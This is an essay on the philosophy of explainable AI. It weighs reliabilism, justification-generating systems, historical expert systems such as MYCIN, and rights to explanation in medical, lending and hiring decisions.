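The philosophical theory behind this position is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say why the process works. Someone who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about how the eye works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical tools under the name computational reliabilism. They argue that if a reliable program calculates a dose of chemotherapy, medical staff have good reason to believe the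 dose is right.

Schmidt and colleagues, who hold that opacity undermines knowledge, would say that a doctor who believed a correct output in this way was merely lucky. A reliabilist would disagree, because the program's reliability makes her belief likely to be true however things look from her own perspective. But a doctor who is deciding whether to use the program needs some evidence that it is reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds, which they call reliability indicators:

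- Verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a poor simplification in it.
- The history of similar methods, including their failures.
- The knowledge of the experts who build and assess the program.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, groups a longer list under three headings: technical performance, the tool's fit with established science, and scrutiny by other researchers and the public. He treats reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, so a good track record is evidence of reliability but not a guarantee.

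His main example shows why he does not think accuracy is enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well it separated the groups. Given one random photo from each group, it would rate the person from the second group as more likely to be a criminal about 95% of the time. Durán misreads the figure as the share of photos the network classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had probably found some real pattern in the original photos.

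Durán nonetheless denies that anybody has good reason to believe the network's outputs, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with what researchers know about crime. Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than accuracy, which brings it closer to the position it opposes. Durán can dismiss the network because he knows that it uses only facial traits, and that is general information about why it produces its outputs. Getting the same kind of information about a tool with hundreds of inputs might require an explanation.

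Another of his examples is a neural network that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare and rated those with asthma as low risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, because hospitals gave asthmatic patients more aggressive care and fewer of them died. But a doctor who took "low risk" to mean "needs less care" could have made a fatal mistake. London attributes the problem in this case to how doctors might use the network. It predicted deaths under standard care, and nobody had shown that it could be used to identify who needed that care. He may be right, but the researchers who found the problem chose a less accurate, more transparent model in which they could adjust the weight of asthma. Seeing what a model relied on was useful to them, even if the doctors who later used it would not need to see this.

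A tool can also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, reportedly did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark, according to Durán, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgment of local clinicians. This does not prove Watson wrong, since local practice may differ for reasons such as cost. Durán admits that he has no general method for weighing conflicting indicators, so a hospital with an accurate tool but doubtful local results would still have to use its own judgment.

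### Beliefs about the output and decisions about the patient

Durán and Jongsma do not think a reliable output settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a tool correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the output and put safety first. They disagree about which risk to take, and an explanation of the tool would not resolve that.

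*Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) sets a substantial minimum for physicians, who should be able to assess whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure and to understand the input data and their quality. The doctor with the sepsis flag meets this requirement when she realises that a seizure may have raised her patient's lactate, but she can do so only if she knows that lactate is one of the inputs.

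Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations give doctors better grounds for belief. Suppose a second program explains the first by drawing a simple decision tree. Unless the doctor can follow how the second program produced the tree, she has no reason to believe that the tree describes the first program correctly, so she seems to need a third program to explain the second. Buijsman replies that this regress is avoidable. For instance, a counterfactual explanation can be correct even if it leaves most of the tool's workings unexplained, and anyone with access to the tool can confirm the explanation by changing the input and running the tool again. Durán and Jongsma also write at one point that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

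### Other ways to get what explanations promise

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan challenges the common view that the opacity of these tools is an important problem in itself. She argues that people usually want explanations as a means to some other end, and that the lack of an explanation need not matter if they can reach that end another way. Buijsman describes how Krishnan applies this argument to justification, discrimination and conflicting judgments.

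On justification, she appeals to reliabilism, as Durán and Jongsma do. Buijsman answers that a doctor wants to know whether to trust a particular output, and that even a reliable tool does worse on unusual cases. Some programs can flag unusual cases, but they cannot show whether the tool has handled a particular one sensibly. An explanation might show this, if the doctor knows enough to judge it.

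Krishnan argues that we can detect discrimination by examining a tool's outputs and training data. In the earlier example, the recruiter Herbert could not know that his tool was biased against Black women. Comparing how often the tool recommended equally qualified applicants from different groups would have revealed the bias, even if the tool relied on proxies that Herbert did not recognise. Krishnan therefore regards explanations as "one tool among many" against discrimination. This is persuasive when somebody has recorded the relevant characteristics, but otherwise an explanation that cites a suspicious input may be the only clue.

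When a person and a tool reach different conclusions, Krishnan thinks it may be enough to know which indicators each of them used. If they used different indicators and agree, their agreement is strong evidence, because both are unlikely to have gone wrong in the same way. If they used the same ones, agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusion is true, but it gives the person some reassurance about how she handled the information. Researchers can often find out which indicators a tool tracks by testing it, without following its steps. But knowing the indicators helps less with disagreements. Buijsman points out that if the doctor and the tool both considered lactate and heart rate and still disagree, the doctor will want to know which of them weighed the indicators better.

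### What an explanation has to add

To see how much an explanation would have to contribute when the tool is more accurate than the person, suppose a doctor and a tool each answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions. The doctor is right in 70% of cases and the tool in 85%, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 200 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 119 cases, and the other combinations are calculated the same way.

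| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 119 | 21 | 140 |
| Doctor wrong | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The doctor and the tool disagree in 51 + 21 = 72 of the 200 cases, and the tool is right in 51 of these, or 71%. Without other information, the doctor does best to follow the tool every time, which gives 170 correct decisions, or 85%. If she could always tell who was right, she would get 119 + 51 + 21 = 191, or 95.5%. Comparing answers can't help with the remaining nine cases, because she and the tool make the same mistake.

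An explanation can help her to get some of the 21 cases that the tool gets wrong and she gets right. But it may also persuade her to overrule the tool in some of the 51 cases where it is right. Let *h* be the share of the 21 cases in which she overrules it, and *f* the share of the 51. Her number of correct decisions is then:

119 + 21*h* + 51(1 − *f*) = 170 + 21*h* − 51*f*

This is more than 170 only if 21*h* is greater than 51*f*, so *h* must be more than 51/21, or about 2.43, times *f*. The explanation therefore helps only if she is more than about 2.43 times as likely to overrule the tool when she is right as when it is right. Suppose the explanation leads her to overrule the tool in 14 of the 21 cases where she is right and 17 of the 51 where it is right. She is then twice as likely to overrule it when she should as when she shouldn't, but she makes only 167 correct decisions, three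 fewer than if she had always followed the tool. If she wrongly overrules it in only 10 cases instead of 17, she makes 174 correct decisions.

The threshold applies to a doctor who would otherwise always follow the tool. A doctor who would otherwise settle disagreements by tossing a coin would get about 155 cases right, so even the explanation that led to 167 correct decisions would help her. The figures assume that the doctor's errors and the tool's are independent, but a tool trained on doctors' past diagnoses may make the same mistakes they do. If both were wrong in 20 cases instead of 9, the tool would be right in 40 of 50 disagreements, and the threshold would rise from 2.43 to 4.

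Now suppose that 40 of the 200 patients have kidney disease, and that the tool is right in only 60% of their cases, or 24. The doctor is still right in 70%, or 28. She should keep her own view for these patients and follow the tool for the other 160, where it is right in 146 cases. She then makes 28 + 146 = 174 correct decisions, as many as with the better of the two explanations. To do this, she needs to know where the tool is reliable, but she doesn't need an explanation of its individual outputs.

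This is a strong argument for reliability testing, but it assumes that somebody has tested the tool separately on such patients. Few hospitals are likely to have done so for people who had a seizure an hour earlier. For those patients, an attribution that shows how much the score depends on lactate may be the doctor's only warning. Explanations may therefore be most useful in situations that the tool's testers did not foresee.

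### The charge of a double standard

If doctors often cannot explain how they reached a judgment, it may seem unfair to demand more from a tool. John Zerilli and colleagues made this objection in 2019. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, quotes their claim that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations" and often invent reasons afterwards. Peters also describes an experiment that philosophers cite in support. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

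London likewise warns against romanticising human judgment, and cites the psychologists Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, who advocated simple algorithms for specific diagnostic and prediction tasks. But a doctor can work through a simple algorithm by hand, so their work suggests that she could sometimes have both accuracy and transparency, which makes it weaker support for opaque tools.

The charge also counts only against people who demand a complete account of a tool's workings, since nobody can give one for a human decision. We do ask people for their reasons, so treating tools the same way would still mean asking for an explanation, though a simplified one. Zerilli accepts this, arguing in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that explainable AI is broadly right to put intelligibility ahead of completeness. Baum and colleagues similarly want Herbert to receive the main considerations behind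 a recommendation.

Peters answers that when people give a reason for a decision, they often commit themselves to it and adjust their later conduct to match. A recruiter who says he rejected someone for lack of experience has cause to treat the next inexperienced applicant the same way, even if that wasn't his original motive. Giving this explanation makes it more accurate. A separate program that explains a tool's output has no such effect on the tool, and people may trust the program's explanations too much because they expect the same commitment.

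Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason, which is plausible. But a recruiter can forget what he said or make an exception for someone he likes, whereas a tool that nobody updates will usually treat identical applicants the same way. If the tool's explanations are faithful, they can be a good guide to its future outputs without the kind of commitment a person makes. Peters's point matters most when an explanation is unfaithful, because the tool will not adjust its later outputs to fit the explanation.

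Tools also warrant a stricter standard than doctors because their mistakes can spread further. A doctor's blind spot affects her own patients, and a colleague with different blind spots may catch the mistake. A tool that hundreds of hospitals use can repeat one mistake in all of them. The stricter standard may apply to testing, however, rather than to explanation.

### Accurate tools and inaccurate decisions

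In his 2026 paper, Buijsman tries to answer the critics of explanations while granting, for the sake of argument, their view that only outcomes matter. He compares this view with John Rawls's account of a criminal trial, in which a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. But a patient's outcome depends on the final decision, which a person usually makes when the stakes are high. The accuracy of decisions made with a tool can therefore differ from the accuracy of the tool itself.

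Buijsman cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People helped by a tool that was right 86% of the time were right in 53.9% of cases, because they kept their first answer in 72% of their disagreements with it. People without the tool were right in 55.5% of cases. If the doctor in the worked example also kept her first answer in 72% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, she would make about 148 correct decisions out of 200, or 74%, while the tool is right in 85%. In other studies people followed tools too readily, which can also make decisions worse.

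It is less certain that explanations are the remedy. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds have made little or no difference in most experiments. He suggests this is because they did not give people a real understanding of the tool. He also points to a few studies in which explanations designed to make the output easy to check reduced overreliance. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues more optimistically that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and tools. A hospital could also try better training, or a rule for when doctors should follow the tool.

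Critics of explanations can accept much of this. London wants hospitals to compare tools with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and such trials would reveal whether doctors ignore a good tool. Durán and Jongsma likewise describe medical AI as a system that includes the physicians who use it. If "reliable" refers to the whole system, including the doctor, Buijsman's evidence shows that many people have measured the wrong thing, but it does not refute the claim that proven reliability is enough.

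Buijsman's other argument is that people need explanations to respond to mistakes. An applicant may accept every fact in his file and still dispute the tool's conclusion. Buijsman argues that the applicant cannot answer the tool's reasoning unless he knows what it was, and that he cannot learn it from data and error rates. Developers face a similar difficulty when they try to prevent a mistake from recurring. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the likely cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but many errors are subtler.

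This shows that explanations can help correct errors, but not that correction always requires them. A rejected applicant can sometimes prove that he was the best candidate without knowing why the tool ranked him low, and a second biopsy can overturn a diagnosis however it was made. Buijsman also admits that developers who know the cause of an error may have few ways to fix it other than retraining the tool on different data.

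He also concedes that if decisions made with an opaque tool turn out better despite all these difficulties, someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain. He doubts that this will happen easily where a person must either accept or reject the tool's verdict, and he would rather give opaque tools tasks that leave that person able to explain the decision without them.

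## The argument that a decision needs a justification, not an account of the tool

A doctor who follows a reliable tool may make the right decision without knowing why it is right. An explanation of the tool may not help her, because the information that produced the output can differ from the facts that make the decision right. In 2026 the philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu concluded that she needs a justification for the decision. They argue that the usual reasons for wanting transparent tools are really reasons for wanting justifications, and that a person who has a justification does not need to know how the tool works.

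### The features that make a decision correct

Muralidharan and Savulescu call a decision correct when it meets the standards that apply to it, and call the facts that make it correct its "correct-making features". For a medical treatment, these include whether the likely result fits the patient's interests and priorities, whether the evidence supports expecting that result, and whether the treatment is fair to other patients. A person understands why a decision is correct to the extent that she believes it is correct because she grasps these features. She doesn't need to grasp all of them. A patient can take her doctor's word for what a drug is likely to do, as long as she sees how the treatment fits her own values. The doctor must also understand the medical evidence.

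On this view, a tool's good track record is not enough to justify a decision based on it. Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a parole board relying on a psychiatrist who is extremely good at predicting reoffending. If the board refuses parole, the prisoner and his family will want to know how it could be true that he is still dangerous, and if it releases him, the public will want to know how it could be true that he is not.

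An explanation of the tool also falls short because most tools work from proxies. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool ranked patients by the likely cost of their care, as a proxy for their need for it. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those the tool selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

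Suppose the health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $1,500 on each chronic illness of a Black patient, and the tool selects anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four illnesses, but a Black patient with four has a predicted cost of $6,000 and would need six to qualify. A faithful explanation would attribute her score to her low past spending, but it would not tell a doctor that patients with low spending can be very ill.

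The doctor would also not learn whether extra care should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most. Muralidharan and Savulescu suggest that predicted cost might be a fair proxy if benefit is the right standard. This seems doubtful, since a patient who has had little care because she could not get it may benefit a great deal from extra care.

### Dave and the argument for palliative care

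In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer and only a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but they would probably cause nausea, mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Food is central to Dave's culture, and he sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it with his community. Palliative care, which would relieve his symptoms without trying to shrink the tumour, therefore suits him better. Neither Dave nor his doctor, Susan, sees this clearly, and Susan is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. The tool recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with his preferences and with his susceptibility to side effects.

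Baum and colleagues would give Susan a reason explanation, from which she would learn that Dave's ethnicity counted in favour of palliative care. She might suspect discrimination and reject a recommendation that was right for him. Checking her own reasoning does not help, because she has overlooked how much food matters to Dave. She knows that the tool is generally more reliable than she is. But the tool is probably wrong if her reasoning is sound in this case, and she cannot tell whether it is.

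Muralidharan and Savulescu would give her Justifiable AI, a hypothetical system in which an opaque model makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subject matter and on moral philosophy, produces an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not describe how the first model reached the recommendation. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) had proposed the system in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, for decisions that doctors share with their patients. In *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu point to existing image classifiers with a similar design, in which one algorithm identifies a bird as a Western grebe and another supplies a justification for the label. In Dave's case, the second model's argument would be that chemotherapy would take away what he values most.

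Susan should check this argument with Dave. The tool has his background from her notes but not his views on food, so the argument is a guess based partly on his ethnicity. The second model might produce the same argument even if he were indifferent to food, and then it would be a stereotype. Susan could also have found out what mattered to him by asking, without any software.

A reason explanation might have prompted her to ask why ethnicity would matter to the choice between chemotherapy and palliative care. That question led the doctor in the example from Lim, Savulescu and colleagues to discover a genetic disposition she had overlooked. Justifiable AI would save her the investigation, but she would still have to check whether its answer was true.

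### What MYCIN could not explain

Developers of medical software encountered the same distinction about forty years earlier. The builders of MYCIN wanted it to explain its advice, and Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts were more likely to accept a program that could do so. When MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection), the doctor could type "why" to see the rule that used her answer. Typing "why" twice more brought up a rule that a patient with bacterial meningitis who takes steroids may be infected with *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria. These printouts were faithful because they showed the rules that produced the advice.

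William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the printouts did not show why the rules were sound. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981; journal version 1983) discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason, and could apply the rule without it.

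Clancey noted that experts who can reason about a rule's justification can also tell when to break the rule, for example when a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work. But he found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. Some justifications that helped students were also false. Students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because they had learned that bacteria eat glucose. Research had discredited that explanation, although the rule was still good.

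Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compared a program that can report its steps but not justify them to a person who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. He worked on a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that becomes poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. For a patient with high blood calcium, the old version could report that it had set a reduction factor of 0.75, but not why a lower dose was sensible. Swartout's version could explain that high calcium and digitalis each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, and that together they can dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm.

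To make this possible, Swartout had another program write the adviser. He gave that program medical facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. The program combined these into specific instructions and recorded how it did so, and XPLAIN drew its justifications from that record. The facts about calcium that justified the lower dose therefore also explained why the adviser lowered it.

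Justifiable AI lacks this connection. A model that learns from data leaves no such record, so the second model has to find an argument afterwards and may find several. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to doubt that even MYCIN's rules had a single objective justification. He wrote that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change.

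### Taking a tool's word on a moral question

If the tool is usually right, it may be unclear why Susan needs an argument. One answer comes from the debate about moral testimony, or taking someone else's word on a moral question. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it because the friend is trustworthy.

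Hills accepts that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but holds that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to give the reasons in her own words and to draw the right conclusion from similar reasons in another case. If Eleanor gives up meat, she does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right, and Hills holds that morally worthy action requires acting for those reasons.

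A doctor who accepts a laboratory's report of a lactate level does not seem to be missing anything of this kind, because the level is a matter of fact. The claim that Dave should have palliative care also involves a judgment about how much a longer life would be worth to him without the things he enjoys. If Susan simply accepts the claim, she will not know what to recommend to a patient who shares Dave's background but not his love of food.

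Other philosophers defend moral testimony. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), argues that relying on it is not wrong in itself. Somebody who knows that she is biased in a dispute may do well to rely on an impartial friend. David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that when another person is more likely to be right, refusing to defer exposes other people to a needless risk of being wronged. This is a serious objection in medicine, where patients suffer most of the harm from a doctor's mistakes. Dave's last months matter more than Susan's moral understanding. But the objection applies only if Susan has evidence that the tool is better than she is at moral questions. Such evidence is hard to get, because hospitals record how long patients survive but rarely whether the treatment suited their values.

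Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree that decisions need justifications but think that people should generally write them. They doubt that a model can learn from facts which ethical principle to follow. It could learn what most people think, but a whole society can approve of a practice as wrong as slavery. Their view is hard to reconcile with *Justifiable AI*, although Savulescu is an author of both 2026 papers. The difference matters less if Susan treats the second model's argument as a suggestion and makes the moral judgment herself.

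Babic and colleagues are also more concerned with how the use of a tool distributes benefits and harms than with any single recommendation. They imagine a tool that ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. The first 50 are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and the other 50 are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Tom, a Black patient, is 57th. Answering his complaint requires a moral defence of the order, based on such things as need, the chance of a successful transplant and fairness, which an account of the tool's calculations would not provide. It is hard to see what that defence could be.

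Babic and colleagues allow that someone might defend even this order if a fair lottery had produced it, though they think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs. If that defense could succeed, whether the order is justified depends partly on how it was produced, so Tom has a reason to ask. If he were told that a fair lottery produced it, he would also have a reason to doubt that, since a fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws.

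### Good arguments for wrong outputs

The second model in Justifiable AI generates an argument for whatever the first one recommends, even when the recommendation is wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that a bad argument may persuade people, but they reply that an argument for a wrong decision has to contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert may notice. They add that people are better at finding flaws in other people's arguments than at constructing sound ones, which is why we have peer review. They also say hospitals should still choose reliable tools, so that doctors see fewer bad arguments. Experiments with persuasive text have tested how often people notice flaws in arguments.

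A justification can mislead by leaving something out. For the patient with the sepsis flag, the second model could produce a justification that truthfully cites the fast heart rate and the danger of sepsis but omits lactate, the reading that the seizure puts in doubt. A faithful attribution would have to include lactate because it must describe what the tool relied on.

Muralidharan and Savulescu also claim that a good argument can outweigh a better track record. They compare tool A, which is right 99% of the time, with tool B, which is right 80% of the time but gives arguments. They say we should follow B if its argument shows that A has made a mistake in a particular case.

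This is true, but the argument has to be very good. Suppose the two tools answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. A is right and B wrong in 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.20 = 198 cases, and B is right and A wrong in 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 8. If the doctor follows B whenever she finds its argument convincing, she makes fewer errors than she would by always following A only if she is convinced in fewer than 8 of the 198 cases where B is wrong, or about 4%, even if she is convinced in all 8 cases where B is right. An argument that cites a decisive fact, such as an allergy that A did not take into account, could meet this standard, but one that merely sounds sensible probably would not.

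### Good arguments that hide a bad cause

An argument can also be reasonable and still hide a bias. Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, who applies for a loan. The first model is biased against Black applicants and recommends refusal. The second produces the argument that Sam's score is below 720, although similar white applicants are usually refused only at around 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who sees one application at a time accepts every recommendation.

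They reply that the bank should regularly check whether its justifications are consistent, and that it would need these checks even if it knew how the model worked. They argue that knowing a model used race does not settle whether it is unfair. Past injustice affects people's ability to repay, so even a model that estimates repayment accurately for every group will tend to rely on race or a proxy for it. They accept that the results may still be unjust. US lending law is stricter and forbids lenders from treating an applicant worse because of race, even if race helps predict repayment.

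Consistency checks may also miss the bias. The second model's justification for refusing Sam could be his score, while its justification for lending to a white applicant with the same score could be the applicant's five years in the same job, even if Sam has been in his job just as long. These justifications do not contradict each other. To find the bias, an auditor would have to compare the full applications and the decisions, not just the justifications.

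Babic and colleagues defend the focus on stated reasons by analogy with US appeals courts, which typically ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really motivated her. They mention one extreme exception, a judge who took a bribe, but the exception may be wider than they suggest. A bribe matters because the judge might have reached the same verdict whatever the merits of the case, and a biased judge might do the same. In US employment law, a rejected applicant can win her case by proving that the employer's stated reason was a pretext for discrimination.

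Muralidharan and Savulescu could answer that the person makes the decision, not the tool. They describe a banker who refuses everyone with a score below 700, on the advice of a model. The model uses a cutoff of 710 for Indian applicants without her knowing, but no Indian applicant happens to score between 700 and 710. She treats everyone as she would have without the software, so her procedure is fair. If the model recommended refusing an Indian applicant with a score of 705, she would notice that this broke her own rule.

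This is persuasive for a banker with a fixed threshold. Herbert, the recruiter in Baum and colleagues' example, has no such rule for choosing three people from ten good applicants. Several shortlists may be defensible, and the second model could give a sound argument for each. If the tool leaves April out because she is a Black woman, Herbert may receive a good argument for a shortlist without her and never learn that it resulted from bias. Baum and colleagues seem right here that he needs to know what influenced the recommendation. He could find out from an explanation or, as Krishnan proposes, by comparing the tool's recommendations for similar applicants from different groups.

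### Predicting and repairing failures

Knowing what produced an output also helps people predict when a tool will fail. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* puts justification ahead of explanation, but grants that knowing how something works is valuable for predicting when it will work. Babushkina's classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them. When it correctly identifies a wolf, a second model could produce a justification based on the animal's muzzle, ears and build. The justification would be sound, but a person who relied on it would not expect the classifier to mistake a dog in the snow for a wolf.

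Muralidharan and Savulescu could reply that the second model would also have to produce an argument for that output, and that the argument would be visibly bad. This reply works if the person can see the photograph. It works less well for a prediction that a patient's cancer will return, because her doctor may be unable to check it for years.

Developers need to know the cause of a failure to repair it. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the racial gap by comparing patients' scores with their health, without an explanation of any single score. To close it, they needed a view about who should receive extra care and the knowledge that the tool predicted cost. When they had it predict a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%. A doctor who used the original tool could not have retrained it, but if she had known that it predicted cost, she could have argued for extra care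 for a very sick patient whose score was low because he had received little treatment.

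## What decision-makers owe to the people affected and to the public

In 2015 an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself. She wanted him to move in with her, and the manager of her apartment building screened him with a program called CrimSAFE. The program reported a disqualifying criminal record, but not what the record was, how old it was or how the case had ended. No court had ever convicted Mikhail of a crime. The manager turned him down. Arroyo could not contest the refusal without knowing what Mikhail had supposedly done, and the manager could not tell her.

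A fourth position holds that decision-makers need explanations because they owe people like Arroyo an account of the decision, and they cannot give an account they do not have. The second claim is less secure than the first, because someone else may be able to give the account. The company behind CrimSAFE could have given Arroyo the details directly, and a hospital can have an office that answers patients' questions. An argument of this kind therefore has to show both what the decision subject can claim and why the person who made the decision must be able to supply it.

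### Self-advocacy before and after a decision

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) describes how Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a complex proprietary model for identifying poor teachers, in its schools in 2009. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why, and Vredenburgh argues that they had a right to an explanation. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on decision-makers that must pass three tests. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no burdens that anyone could reasonably reject.

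The interest in question is informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them under an institution's rules. Someone who knows the hiring rules for a job can spend years acquiring the right qualifications. She can also hold decision-makers to account afterwards for mistakes and unfairness. The ability to plan depends on the ability to hold decision-makers to account, since it makes little sense to plan for years if an error could end the plan and nobody would correct it. Vredenburgh adds a third ability, to have an informed say in what the rules should be.

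She thinks this interest is weighty in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and where some have power over others, such as courts, welfare offices, and private firms that control goods people need. Officials there may act for bad reasons, and they know little about the lives of the people they decide about. The institutions are legitimate and fair only if people can follow the rules and get mistakes corrected. For the same reason, we think it wrong to punish somebody who had no chance to find out what the law required.

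People with evidence of wrongdoing can sometimes challenge a decision without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, although neither of them had an explanation. Vredenburgh argues that evidence alone would not protect most applicants in his position, because they have no lawyer in the family and would not have realised that anything was wrong. An applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score probably does not know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs the employer's reasons for using the score in order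 to object.

A regulator that audited hiring software could also protect her, and might find patterns that no single applicant could see. But she would not learn from an audit how to prepare for her next application.

Vredenburgh proposes two kinds of explanation. To hold decision-makers to account, people need a justification, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it or for applying it to them. To plan, people need to know the rule and what generally causes the result it rewards, such as what helps borrowers repay their loans. Neither kind describes how a tool processed a particular case. She accepts that giving everyone a personalised explanation would cost too much, and asks only for a high-level description of the rules and free expert help in using it.

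An Australian program known as Robodebt shows how much a high-level description can reveal. To find people who had received too much in benefits, it treated annual income as if it had been earned evenly over the year. In an invented example, a seasonal worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims benefits in the other 13, when she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. The program spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, crediting her with $1,000 in each. It therefore calculates an overpayment of 0.50 × (1,000 − 150) = $425 for each fortnight in which she claimed benefits, or $5,525 in total, although she owes nothing. Anyone who has done seasonal work could find this mistake from a description of the rule, without seeing the program's code.

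Most learned tools don't have a rule that is so easy to state. For these, Vredenburgh suggests describing a simpler model whose outputs closely match the tool's. This is riskier for accountability than for planning, because a description that fits 95% of cases is a good guide for future applicants, but a disputed decision may well be among the other 5%.

Her right also requires less of the individual decision-maker than the argument from responsibility did. A recruiter could satisfy it by knowing the criteria and why the company uses them, but not if the criteria were whatever the tool had learned and nobody at the company could describe them.

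### Shaping a life and making sense of it

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, tests the forward-looking part of this argument on GOV-1, an imaginary program whose only fault is opacity. GOV-1 uses a questionnaire to choose candidates for all government jobs. It is fair, and it chooses better than any team of people. Applicants can ask for a second review by other means, and the government is accountable for GOV-1's mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who hopes for a government career cannot tell whether to work for high grades or try to go on an international exchange. She may have given up her role in the student union for an extra maths course that GOV-1 ignores.

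Vaassen argues that understanding why something happened means knowing what caused it and how changing the causes would have changed the result. If a tool is opaque to someone, she therefore lacks the knowledge she would need to influence its outputs. When those outputs determine whether she gets a job or a college place, she is less able to shape her life according to her own goals, which is what Vaassen means by autonomy. A better track record would not solve this problem, because it arises even with GOV-1, whose record is already excellent.

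The explanation she needs can leave out most of the tool's workings, but it has to describe patterns that hold in many situations. For example, every applicant needs to know if almost nobody gets a job without a degree, but hardly anyone needs to know if a Twitter handle without numerals improves the chances of one narrow group of applicants by 0.02%.

This knowledge is less useful when people compete. Suppose GOV-1 picks the best three candidates, and ten others learn that six more points would have put them on the list. That is true of each of them if the others' scores stay the same, but if all ten earn the extra points, at least seven will still miss out. They may also earn the points without becoming better civil servants, for example by joining clubs they never attend, and GOV-1 would then choose less well. To avoid this, Vredenburgh proposes telling people what produces the result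 the institution wants, rather than which signs of it the institution measures. But that advice helps an applicant only if the tool rewards what produces that result.

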